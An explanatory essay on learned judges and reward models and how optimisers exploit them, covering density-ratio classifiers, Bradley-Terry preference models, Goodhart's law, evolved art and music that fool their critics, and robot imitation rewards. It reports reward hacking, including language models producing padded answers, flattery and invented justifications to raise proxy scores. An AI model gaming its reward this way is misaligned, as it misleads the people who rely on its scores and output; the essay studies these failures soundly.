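# Judges learned from human examples and how optimisation exploits them

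## How a judge is learned from human examples and then optimised against

A learned judge is a program that scores work, such as melodies, paintings, short stories, software repairs or the movements of a robot arm, after training on examples that people made or graded. Programmers use learned judges when they cannot write a rule for the quality they want. Nobody has a formula for a good story, but many people can supply good stories or say which of two they prefer. A judge can also score far more work than any person has time to read, so a second program, the generator, can produce work in bulk and change in whatever way raises its scores. Researchers tried versions of this on computer music in the 1990s, and companies that train large language models now rely on it.

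Optimising a generator against a learned judge often goes wrong. The judge can rank ordinary stories much as a reader would and still give its top scores to stories no reader wants, which the generator then tends to produce. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results in current language models, which include padded answers, flattery of the user and invented justifications. Testing the judge beforehand gives limited protection. *Reward Learning*, Liu's Stanford course notes, points out that a judge can look accurate on validation data and still fail once a generator searches for whatever maximises its score.

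Suppose an editor has 50 short stories by human writers, called the human set, and wants a language model to write more stories of the same quality. The editor cannot read every draft, so the judge's score, called the proxy score, stands in for the editor's opinion. To find out whether the drafts really improved, an experimenter needs a score from a more reliable source, either people or a stronger model, called the gold score.

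### A classifier that separates two sets

One way to build the judge is for the editor to train a classifier to distinguish the human stories from a second set, called the contrast set. The contrast stories are usually machine-written, and here they could be 50 stories that the language model wrote before any tuning. For each story, the classifier outputs a number D between 0 and 1, the probability that the story came from the human set. Training penalises the classifier by −log D on each human story and by −log(1 − D) on each contrast story, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

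With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible classifier, the best value of D has a simple form. Write p_human(x) for the probability that the process behind the human set produces story x, and p_contrast(x) for the same probability under the process behind the contrast set. If the two piles are equally large, story x contributes this to the quantity that training maximises:

p_human(x) · log D + p_contrast(x) · log(1 − D)

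The slope with respect to D is p_human(x)/D − p_contrast(x)/(1 − D). Setting it to zero and solving gives

D(x) = p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p_contrast(x))

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this result in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for the case where the contrast set is the generator's own output. Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the denominator and leaves the odds, p_human(x)/p_contrast(x). The logarithm of the odds is a log density ratio, which measures on a log scale how many times more probable the story is under the human process than under the contrast process.

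Suppose the classifier can detect only whether a story breaks off mid-conversation. If 60% of the human stories do and 20% of the contrast stories do, a story that breaks off gets D = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, which is odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.10. A story that doesn't gets 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.33.

The score measures how well a feature distinguishes the human stories from the contrast set, not whether it makes a story good. Suppose the editor keeps the same 50 human stories but takes the contrast set from a different language model, whose stories break off mid-conversation 90% of the time. The feature's score drops to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4, which turns a reward into a penalty even though the editor's taste has not changed.

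A feature can also score high while being rare in human work. One found in 2% of human stories and 0.1% of contrast stories earns D = 0.95, well above the score for a feature that most of the human writers used. A generator optimised against this judge is rewarded for putting the rare feature into every story. Its output then drifts away from the distribution of human-made work while its score for human likeness rises.

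When a story resembles neither pile, both probabilities are close to zero, and in the limit the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Goodfellow and colleagues remark in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined outside the two distributions. A real neural network still returns a number, by extending whatever pattern fitted the training stories. No example corrects that number, so a page that repeats the word "rain" two thousand times might score 0.02 or 0.99.

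Even between the two piles, a highly accurate judge can get the ratio badly wrong. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann trained classifiers on pairs of widely differing distributions. They found that a classifier could sort the samples almost perfectly while misjudging how much more probable each sample was under one distribution than the other. In a toy problem with a single parameter to fit, the estimate was still far off after 10,000 samples, and the error fell only linearly as the data grew exponentially. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) describes an extreme case in which samples from two bell curves do not overlap and the fitted weight grows towards infinity, although the true weight is finite. A contrast set of clumsy machine stories would put the editor in roughly this position. The judge would sort the piles without error, but its scores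 would be of little use for telling a decent draft from an excellent one.

### The limits of fifty stories

None of the editor's 50 stories happens to be in the second person, but second-person stories could still make up about 6% of good human stories. This figure comes from a shortcut medical statisticians use when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule: with zero events in n cases, and n above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. If the true share were 6%, a random draw of 50 good stories would include none in the second person about one time in twenty-two. If a few of the contrast stories use the second person, the classifier could learn to treat it as a sure sign of machine writing.

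Chance also produces false signals. Suppose there are a thousand irrelevant features, each present in half of all stories whoever wrote them. With 50 stories in each pile, around fifty of those features will differ in frequency between the piles by 20 percentage points or more by chance, and a flexible classifier can use them all. This slightly reduces its accuracy on new stories. The harm is greater under optimisation, because the generator raises its score by adopting each of these features.

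### A reward model fitted to comparisons

The editor could instead show readers two stories at a time and ask which is better. A judge whose score then serves as the reward in training is a reward model, and developers usually fit it to human comparisons of this kind, since, as Liu notes, people often find relative judgements easier than absolute marks. The standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which sports analysts use to rate teams. It gives each story A a score r(A) and sets

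P(reader prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean readers split evenly. A gap of 1 means 73% prefer the higher-scoring story, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the readers' actual choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies as logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model is therefore a classifier, like the editor's first judge, but it separates preferred from rejected work rather than human from machine work.

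The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. If every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, a different arbitrary constant can be added to each prompt's scores, again with no effect. A ghost story and a comic story written in response to different prompts may therefore both score 3 but differ considerably in quality.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out what the formula assumes about people. Each story has one fixed value, each reader adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between biases follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. This is a strong simplification. If half the readers love horror and half detest it, a horror story and its rival get equal fitted scores, which don't show that the readers disagreed.

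Data are scarce here too. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard, where people made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In a typical preference dataset each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, too few to estimate N separate scores. For the editor that would mean 25 comparisons among 50 stories. Fitting works only because the network computes each score from features that stories share, which also lets it score stories nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, such a network's predicted preferences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. But their bound is on the average error, so errors can still be large on unusual stories, and optimisation tends to lead to such stories.

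### Four optimisers

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a judge. The generator writes n stories, the judge scores them, and the editor keeps the top one. The generator never changes, so every winner is a story it could have written without the judge.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator, which is called the policy in this setting. The policy writes a story and receives the score as a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the choices behind high-scoring stories more probable. For a language model, each choice is the next word or word fragment. The reward often comes only at the end of the text, which makes it hard to tell which choices led to it.

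Evolutionary search keeps a population of outputs, or of small programs that make them. The judge scores each member, the best survive, and altered or recombined copies of the survivors form the next generation. This method needs only a score from the judge, whereas gradient ascent must also compute how the score would change if each part of the output changed slightly. It then moves every part in the direction that raises the score. Gradient ascent suits images better than text because pixels, unlike words, vary smoothly.

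All four can run against a frozen judge, one that nobody updates while the generator improves. A frozen judge's contrast set soon goes out of date. The judge that gave D = 0.75 to stories breaking off in mid-conversation would keep giving that score even if the generator learned to end every story that way. Retraining the classifier with the generator's new stories as the contrast set would lower the score to 0.6/(0.6 + 1.0), or 0.375, so the generator would then gain by using the ending less. Once the generator used it in 60% of stories, as the human writers do, D would equal one half and the judge would no longer favour or penalise the ending.

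Goodfellow and colleagues built a training method on this principle, the generative adversarial network. A generator and a discriminator, a judge trained to tell human examples from the generator's output, take turns improving against each other. In theory, the generator eventually reproduces the human distribution exactly, and the discriminator gives every example a probability of one half of being human. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) restates the aim in terms of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the gap between two distributions, which training minimises when the discriminator is ideal.

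The proof assumes unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that training the discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would make it overfit. With 50 stories, it could memorise them all. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn of collapse, in which the generator trains too long between discriminator updates and loses variety by settling on a few outputs that the discriminator currently accepts.

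### Measuring how far the generator has moved

Researchers track the generator's movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original generator and q the optimised one, then

KL(q‖p) = the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of log(q(y)/p(y))

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree and rises as q favours outputs that p rarely produced. If the original generator broke off mid-conversation 20% of the time and the new one breaks off 60% of the time, with nothing else changed, the divergence is 0.6·log 3 + 0.4·log 0.5, or about 0.38 nats. If the new generator always breaks off, the divergence is log 5, or about 1.61 nats.

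For best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone. Rank all the stories the generator might write by proxy score, and let u, between 0 and 1, be a story's position in that ranking. A single random story has u spread evenly. The best of n lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The log ratio between the two is log n + (n − 1)·log u, and the average of log u over the winning stories is −1/n. Hence

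KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, that is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. It grows slowly, to 5.9 nats for a thousand drafts and 10 for sixty thousand.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, whose divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one, which is certainly true of short stories. The paper also gives an upper bound of n/(n + 1) on how often the best of n beats a fresh single draw by the judge's own score, which is 94% for 16 drafts.

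KL divergence measures how far optimisation has moved a generator from its original version. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, because best-of-n searches close to the original generator while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last. They advise against using KL to compare the two methods. KL is still a useful gauge of optimisation within one method, and many developers subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the generator close to the original.

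### Two ways a proxy fails

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The more familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide the law into four mechanisms. One involves interventions that break a causal link, and another involves agents with their own goals. The other two, regressional and extremal, require only a selector and an imperfect score.

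Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. Let the proxy score be true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. A high score then reflects some mixture of good writing and good luck, and Gao and colleagues give the expected proportions:

expected true quality = proxy score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a draft with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true quality of 2. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the expected quality falls to 1. The editor's chosen draft will be worse than its score on average, but it is still the best choice because the draft with the highest proxy score also has the highest expected quality. A held-out judge, which takes no part in the optimisation, would reveal the gap between score and quality. If its errors are independent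 of the first judge's, it will give the chosen draft an average score of 2 in the equal-variance case.

In this model, true quality rises at half the rate of the proxy score. Over-optimisation, where the proxy score keeps climbing while the gold score drops, therefore requires something more, possibly heavy-tailed error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of true quality, proxy and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores. An extremely high score is then most likely the result of a single very large error, and selecting harder on the proxy lowers true quality.

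The other candidate is extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the outputs into a region where the learned relationship no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model can learn that longer is always better, and the generator will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. They expect this mechanism to account for most of the decline they measured in true quality. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The judge may have been trained on too few observations to reveal the true relationship, or the relationship may really be different at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design limit. A judge trained on 50 stories is exposed to both problems, and severely to the first.

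*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. The extremal form is also harder to detect, because a held-out judge trained on the same 50 stories has the same gaps and may well extrapolate in the same direction. Agreement between the two judges would therefore prove little about a story unlike anything in the training sets.

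In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave a formal criterion for when optimising a proxy reward can reduce the true reward. They call the two rewards a hackable pair, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant and so does not distinguish between policies.

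No judge trained on 50 stories will match the editor's ranking of every possible generator, so every such judge is hackable by this standard. The paper that defines this standard calls it strict, because a single bad pair of policies is enough to make a judge hackable, even if no optimiser would ever move between them. Experiments are needed to show how soon a real optimiser reaches such a pair and how much quality it loses on the way.

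## Evolved music and pictures scored by networks trained on human works

One of the first such experiments used bebop, the fast and intricate jazz that the saxophonist Charlie Parker helped create in the 1940s. In *Induction and Recapitulation of Deep Musical Structure* (1995), Spector and Alpern evolved small computer programs that took a musical phrase as input and returned another in response, as jazz players do when they trade solos.

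They used genetic programming, a form of evolutionary search in which each member of the population is a program and new programs are made mainly by swapping pieces of code between the better ones. In a version from the year before, the scores came from hand-written rules based on a jazz textbook. The rules covered the balance between new and familiar notes and rhythms, how the reply related to the phrase it answered, the number of leaps and the coherence of the rhythm.

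### A critic trained on Charlie Parker

For the 1995 version, Spector and Alpern wanted a critic that learned its standards from the music itself. Spector's project page describes a three-layer neural network trained on a small set of Parker's melodies, in one-measure phrases. It had 192 input units, 96 in the middle layer and 2 outputs, the usual arrangement for sorting examples into two classes. The evolved programs worked on a memory of 96 cells, so the 192 inputs were probably the call and the response side by side. If the layers were fully connected, the network had more than 18,000 adjustable weights, which is a lot to fit using a small set of melodies.

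One program that evolved under this critic responded to the opening measure of Parker's "Billie's Bounce" with a dense run of several times as many notes as Parker had written. According to an entry on Spector and Alpern in W. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, the high-scoring music did not appeal to the author artistically, and neither had the high-scoring music under the hand-written rules.

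The generator had also changed, which made the critic's task harder. The 1994 programs combined musical operations, such as inverting or reversing a melody, so even a poor program returned something derived from a tune. The 1995 programs mostly used general instructions for copying blocks of memory, looping and adding, which can fill a measure with almost anything. A network trained on only a few melodies now had to reject all the unmusical results.

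Spector and Alpern also tried a hybrid critic, which combined the network with hand-written criteria. Such rules are useful because they cover cases the examples leave out. A rule against too many leaps applies to every melody, however strange, and its author knows roughly what it will do. Under the hybrid critic, the evolved answer to "Billie's Bounce" was much sparser, with about as many notes as Parker's own measure. This removed the most obvious excess but didn't necessarily make the music better.

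GenJam, a program that models a novice jazz improviser, relied on human mentors to judge its phrases, and their listening time limited how fast it could improve. In *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996) trained a network on the mentors' feedback to relieve them, but reported that this approach also failed. Johanson's *GP Music System Page* describes a similar project at the University of Birmingham, which trained networks on people's ratings of musical sequences so that the networks could replace the raters.

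### One user's taste in pictures

In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims showed that a person could breed pictures by picking favourites from a set of images. His program made the next set by altering and recombining the mathematical expressions behind the chosen images. Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, wanted a network to learn a user's preferences from such sessions and then evolve similar pictures without the user. They trained five network designs on images the user had evaluated and reported successes and shortcomings.

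The networks fitted the ratings they trained on but could barely predict new ones. In *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics* (2007), Machado, Romero and Manaris report that the best design had an error of 0.20 on test images. Random ratings, drawn in the same proportions as the training ratings, would have had an error of 0.24. The network's error was therefore about a sixth lower than that of guessing, so an evolutionary search could still find plenty of pictures that the network rated wrongly.

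Machado and colleagues saw three difficulties with the method. People do not rate consistently, especially when they are tired or bored with a style. No set of rated images can represent everything the system might produce. And a network that copied the user's ratings perfectly would probably lead evolution back to pictures like those the user had already bred.

### Famous paintings against the system's own pictures

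Machado and colleagues therefore trained a neural network without ratings, teaching it to tell works by human artists from computer-generated images. The human set was 3,322 works by fourteen well-known artists, including Monet, van Gogh, Picasso and Dalí. The computer-generated set was 3,500 random images from their own system, NEvAr, which evaluates a mathematical formula at each point of the picture and turns the result into a colour. They then evolved a population of 50 images over 50 generations, searching for images that the network would classify as paintings. After each search, they added all 2,500 images to the computer-generated set, retrained the network and started the next round.

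A separate program reduced each picture to a list of measurements, and the network received only these. The version that guided evolution used 41 of them. Some measured complexity, by compressing the image and comparing the loss of quality with the saving in space. Others measured the average and spread of hue, saturation and brightness, or how steeply the frequency of values fell from the most common to the least common. The rest estimated fractal dimension, which describes how much finer detail appears as one looks more closely.

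Two outputs, each between 0 and 1, gave the degree to which an image belonged with the paintings (O₁) and with NEvAr's images (O₂). The proxy score combined them:

score = 10 × ((1 + O₁ − O₂) / 2)²

An image counted as a painting if it scored above 4.9 and as one of NEvAr's own if it scored below 0.9. A classifier whose outputs were always near 0 or 1 would give evolution no gradual improvements to select, so the researchers made room for intermediate scores by ignoring any output error smaller than 0.3 during training.

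Each round below started from the same random population. The error is the 30 trained networks' average on images held back from training. The last two columns give the highest score in the first and final populations.

| Round | Images in both sets | Held-back images misclassified | Best score at start | Best score at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,822 | 0.64% | 0.55 | 9.89 |
| 2 | 9,322 | 0.76% | 0.03 | 9.97 |
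| 3 | 11,822 | 0.56% | 0.55 | 9.64 |
| 4 | 14,322 | 0.67% | 0.01 | 9.98 |
| 5 | 16,822 | 0.59% | 0.00 | 9.98 |
| 6 | 19,322 | 0.54% | 0.00 | 9.36 |
| 7 | 21,822 | 0.59% | 0.18 | 8.48 |
| 8 | 24,322 | 0.55% | 0.00 | 9.90 |
| 9 | 26,822 | 0.51% | 0.01 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 29,322 | 0.59% | 0.00 | 9.80 |
| 11 | 31,822 | 0.56% | 0.01 | 9.97 |
| 12 | 34,322 | 0.58% | no search | no search |

The judge was very accurate by ordinary standards, making fewer than eight errors per thousand images in every round. This rate is slightly too favourable, because some of NEvAr's images occur more than once and so appear in both the training and the held-back images. Even so, evolution beat the judge in all eleven searches. Retraining sometimes slowed the search. In round 11 the best score stayed below 0.5 for fifteen generations, then jumped to 6.58 in the sixteenth and was above 9 soon afterwards.

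The style changed from round to round. NEvAr's random images tended to be either very simple or close to noise, while paintings usually fall between the two, so the first search settled on images of medium complexity. By round 11 the search had converged on pale or greyish pictures in a few hues, unlike those of earlier rounds.

Machado and colleagues use an invented example to show why a higher score need not mean a closer resemblance to paintings. Suppose an image has only two features, x and y. The paintings cluster around (4, 3) and the system's images around (6, 4), and the network learns to call anything with x below 5.5 a painting. An image at (0, 10) passes easily, although it lies about 8.1 units from the centre of the paintings and the system's old images were centred only 2.2 units away. Retraining can exclude that image by adding a lower limit on x or a condition on y, but other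 images far from the paintings can still pass. Such images are improbable under both distributions in the density ratio, and training does not determine their scores.

Machado and colleagues also trained networks that did not guide the search, using other selections of the measurements, and the results support this account. Between rounds 1 and 12, the error of networks that used all 246 measurements fell from 0.48% to 0.41%, while the error of networks limited to 18 of the guiding judge's 41 measurements rose from 1.6% to 2.4%. Evolution had made its images harder to tell from paintings on the measurements used to score them, but the other measurements, most of them taken from separate regions of each picture, still distinguished them.

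Retraining also made the judge reject more paintings by people. Machado and colleagues tested the networks that had guided rounds 1 and 11 on pictures from other sources. The first network classed 99.7% of 2,000 masterpieces by other artists as paintings, and the later one classed 96.9% as paintings. For 947 paintings from an internet image search, the share fell from 96.4% to 90.9%. The judge had become better at recognising NEvAr's images. Of 278 that students had bred by hand and submitted to an online gallery, it classed 10% as paintings, down from 18%. Machado and colleagues say that retraining refined the judge without seriously harming its ability to recognise paintings, which is fair for the masterpieces but more generous for the internet paintings.

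### Eight times as many paintings

The judge might have been weak because it had too few paintings to learn from. In 2013 Correia, Machado and colleagues, in *Feature selection and novelty in computational aesthetics*, repeated the contest with 25,000 paintings, 25,000 random images and 804 possible measurements. An automatic procedure chose a subset of the measurements at the start of each round. They ran the experiment twice, first with a procedure that added useful measurements one at a time, then with one that removed unneeded measurements.

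Both first-round networks classified every test image correctly. Evolution guided by these networks still produced 1,165 images that passed as paintings in one experiment and 1,451 in the other. It produced such images in all eleven rounds, for totals of 10,534 and 9,073. The first network led evolution towards noisy, highly complex colour images, and the second towards bright, low-contrast images with noisy backgrounds. Both kinds were rare among the simple random images in the contrast set. Correia and colleagues write that the results "do not match" the paintings.

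Correia and colleagues kept the contrast set at a fixed size by replacing old random images with newly evolved ones, which may have helped the generator. The number of successful images fell to 70 in round 10 of the first experiment, then rose to 1,184 in round 11, when few of the original random images remained. The researchers suspect that the replacements had removed examples the judge still needed.

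In 2019, Correia, Machado and colleagues reported a larger version in *Breaking the Mould*. It began with 26,238 artworks and an equal number of random images, and kept the old images when adding new ones. Each round ran 30 separate searches, which could select parents for differing from earlier images as well as for scoring highly. The first round produced 38,283 images that passed as human work, about a quarter of everything it generated. After discarding near-duplicates, the researchers added 30,110 of these to the contrast set.

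With that one addition, only 1,426 images passed in round 2, and the successful searches needed an average of 18 generations to find their first, up from fewer than four in round 1. Later additions brought no steady improvement. The number of passing images fell to 191 in round 8 but was back up to 842 in round 13, the last one reported. At least seven of the 30 searches succeeded in every round.

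### Failure or search for novelty

Machado, Correia and their colleagues mainly wanted a system that would keep changing its style without human direction. Most of their experiments failed to produce pictures that resembled paintings, but they still counted a picture as a success if it was unlike anything the system had made before. They added each such picture to the contrast set so that evolution would have to produce something different next time.

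In *Breaking the Mould*, Correia and colleagues deleted a human artwork from the human set whenever the retrained network mistook it for one of the system's images, reasoning that the system had already explored that style. By the end they had removed 649 works, including engravings, drawings by M. C. Escher and paintings by Mondrian, Picasso and Rothko. After round 13 they removed four of Monet's views of Waterloo Bridge, because evolution had produced images that the network could confuse with them. If the aim had been to imitate human art, those close matches would have been the experiment's best result.

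A search for novelty can also exploit a weak judge. Many of the best-scoring images in round 1 were so dark and low in contrast that some looked like a single flat colour. Several of the network's measurements ignore contrast, so the images could score well for structure that became visible only after the researchers adjusted the colours. Such an image may be new by the judge's measurements but give a viewer nothing to look at. Star shapes also returned round after round, although the method was meant to abandon its old styles. Correia and colleagues suggest that a single black-and-white star in the original contrast set, which the first network had wrongly accepted as human, may have caused this.

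The researchers liked much of the output. They thought the first-round images resembled those that people breed by hand, and one of them, shown a page of these images, asked why the chapter included user-guided work. They describe round 13 as a real change of style, with more detailed images and new effects of light. The researchers have long experience of evolved art, but they also built the system and chose which images to print. Correia and colleagues planned to test whether people could tell the first-round images from hand-bred ones.

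It is also unclear how much the paintings contributed. Machado and colleagues included them as a fixed point to keep the images related to human taste, knowing the warning of the music researchers Peter Todd and Gregory Werner that critics which evolve without human influence soon develop tastes of their own. They expected the images to approach the paintings erratically but surely, provided that the search and the classifier could both keep up. Thirteen rounds in the largest experiment did not establish this, although the Monet-like images are some evidence for it. Adversarial networks rely on a similar expectation, but their generator keeps what it has learned between updates, whereas evolution here restarted from random images in every round. None of the three studies reports a run with photographs in place of the paintings, which would have helped to separate the influence of the paintings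 from the pressure to be different.

### Fooling images

The judges of paintings were small networks that worked from a limited list of measurements. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tested whether a large network trained directly on the pixels of far more pictures would be harder to exploit. Their judge was AlexNet, an image classifier trained on about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, from school buses to starfish. They evolved images to raise the network's confidence that each belonged to a given category.

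When evolution worked on formulas that generate regular patterns, the classifier's median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 generations. People could not recognise most of the images, such as the alternating yellow and black bands that the classifier labelled a school bus. Nguyen and colleagues point out that evolution only needed to produce features that set one category apart from the other 999, so stripes of the right colours were enough without wheels or windows. They also note that a classifier of this kind divides up the whole space of possible images, including enormous regions that contain no photographs, and can be most confident far from the boundaries between its categories. Training on more photographs makes those boundaries more accurate where photographs occur, but leaves most of the space empty.

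Nguyen and colleagues then tried the remedy that Machado and colleagues had used. They gave the fooling images a category of their own, retrained the network and evolved new images against it. The network's median confidence in the evolved images fell from 88% to 12%. The same procedure failed for a smaller network that recognised handwritten digits. Even after fifteen rounds of retraining, evolution still produced meaningless images that the network classified as digits with more than 99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that evolved patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits. If so, retraining helps most when the generator's output is easiest to tell apart from the human examples.

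The researchers also entered some of the fooling images in a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted about a third of its submissions. The jury accepted the images and gave them an award.

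## Imitation rewards and success classifiers in robot control

People can agree more easily on whether a robot has opened a drawer than on whether an evolved picture resembles a painting. Robot control therefore usually has a clear gold score, supplied by a simulator or a person watching the arm, which shows when a learned judge has rewarded the wrong behaviour. Researchers still need learned judges for robots that work from camera images, because it is hard to write a rule that decides from pixels whether a cloth lies smoothly over a box.

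### Imitating an expert from a few demonstrations

The simplest way to learn from an expert is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each situation. Small errors then carry the robot into situations the expert never met, where the network predicts worse still. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the prediction with a judge, adapting the generative adversarial network to a robot that acts over time. The method starts from a few expert trajectories, which are sequences of states (such as joint angles and speeds) paired with the expert's actions. Training then repeats three steps:

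1. The current policy controls the robot for a while and produces trajectories of its own.
2. The discriminator takes a training step towards telling the expert's state–action pairs from the policy's.
3. The policy takes a training step towards higher reward. Each pair earns −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that the pair came from the expert. A limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies stops noisy rewards from changing the policy too much at once.

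The discriminator scores one pair at a time, but reinforcement learning adds up rewards over the whole trajectory. The policy therefore also learns to return to states the expert would have visited, which behavioural cloning does not teach.

Ho and Ermon tried the method on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. The demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward, not from humans. Each trajectory supplied about 50 state–action pairs. The table gives the average true reward for six of the tasks, with the smallest number of trajectories tried on each.

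| Task | Expert trajectories | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial imitation | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balance a pole) | 1 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (move a fingertip to a target) | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

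Adversarial imitation matched the expert on HalfCheetah and Hopper with two hundred state–action pairs. On Reacher, it did worse with four trajectories than random actions, which scored −43, but came close to the expert with eleven trajectories. The method also needed many simulator steps, 25 million for Hopper and 75 million for Humanoid, which Ho and Ermon say is comparable to training the expert from the true reward.

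### Rewards that change how long an episode lasts

The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative because D lies between 0 and 1. A robot that completes its task ends that attempt, called an episode, and gives up any reward it could have earned by continuing. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used a small example in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* to show that a robot can therefore earn more reward by delaying completion than by copying the expert.

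Suppose a robot has to go from a start to a halfway point and then to a goal. The expert does this in two moves. The agent goes to the halfway point, back to the start, to the halfway point again and then to the goal. The move from start to halfway makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 0.5. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. The backward move never occurs in the demonstrations, so D = 0. These values give rewards of 0.693, 1.099 and 0. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, the totals are

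expert's route: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

route with a detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.693 + 0.970 × 1.099 = 2.44

The detour earns more reward even though the discriminator has scored every move correctly. Retraining the discriminator does not remove the incentive to take the detour. However many times the agent goes back, half of its moves still go from start to halfway, so the reward for that move stays at 0.693.

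Some versions of the method use log D as the reward, which is always negative and creates the opposite problem. A walking robot that imitates its expert perfectly, so that D = 0.5 at every step, receives −0.693 per step, or about −69 over a long episode with the same discounting. If it falls over immediately and the discriminator gives that move D = 0.01, the episode ends with a total reward of log 0.01, or about −4.6, which is much higher than the reward for walking perfectly.

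The formula can also make a judge look better than it is. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so any constant positive reward encourages it to stay upright. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, which removed all information about the expert. The policy still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, so the formula may account for some of the success on Hopper in the table above. HalfCheetah's episodes have a fixed length, so its result is better evidence that the discriminator learned something useful.

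Kostrikov and colleagues recorded 600 demonstrations by people who steered a simulated arm in virtual reality, either reaching for a block or pushing one block next to another. These tasks reward speed, and a policy trained with the positive formula, −log(1 − D), failed completely. The researchers then added a state to represent the time after an episode ends and let the discriminator score it too. An agent that finished as the expert did could now keep collecting reward in that state, so it no longer lost reward by finishing, and the policy quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

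*Robometer* (2026), which presents a general-purpose reward model for robots, manually corrects the sign of the reward by subtracting 1 from the model's score at every step except a successful one. The score lies between 0 and 1, so the robot can't gain reward by loitering. The model also detects success, so a false detection can end the episode and let the policy avoid further penalties.

### Telling the expert from the agent by irrelevant details

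A discriminator that works from camera images can find many differences between expert and agent that are unrelated to skill. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) used 100 demonstrations by people with a hand controller to train a simulated arm to lift a red cube. The true score was the number of steps, out of 200, in which the arm had solved the task. A strengthened form of adversarial imitation scored about 165. When the researchers added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task, its score fell to about 30.

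The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of the 100 demonstrations, and could identify an image as the agent's if they stood anywhere else. The agent could not choose where the blocks started, so even a perfect lift could receive a low score, whereas the evolved pictures received high scores they did not deserve. The reward therefore no longer helped the agent improve. This problem grows as the agent gets better. At first the discriminator can distinguish the agent from the expert by its clumsy movements, but once the agent moves like the expert, it can use only irrelevant differences.

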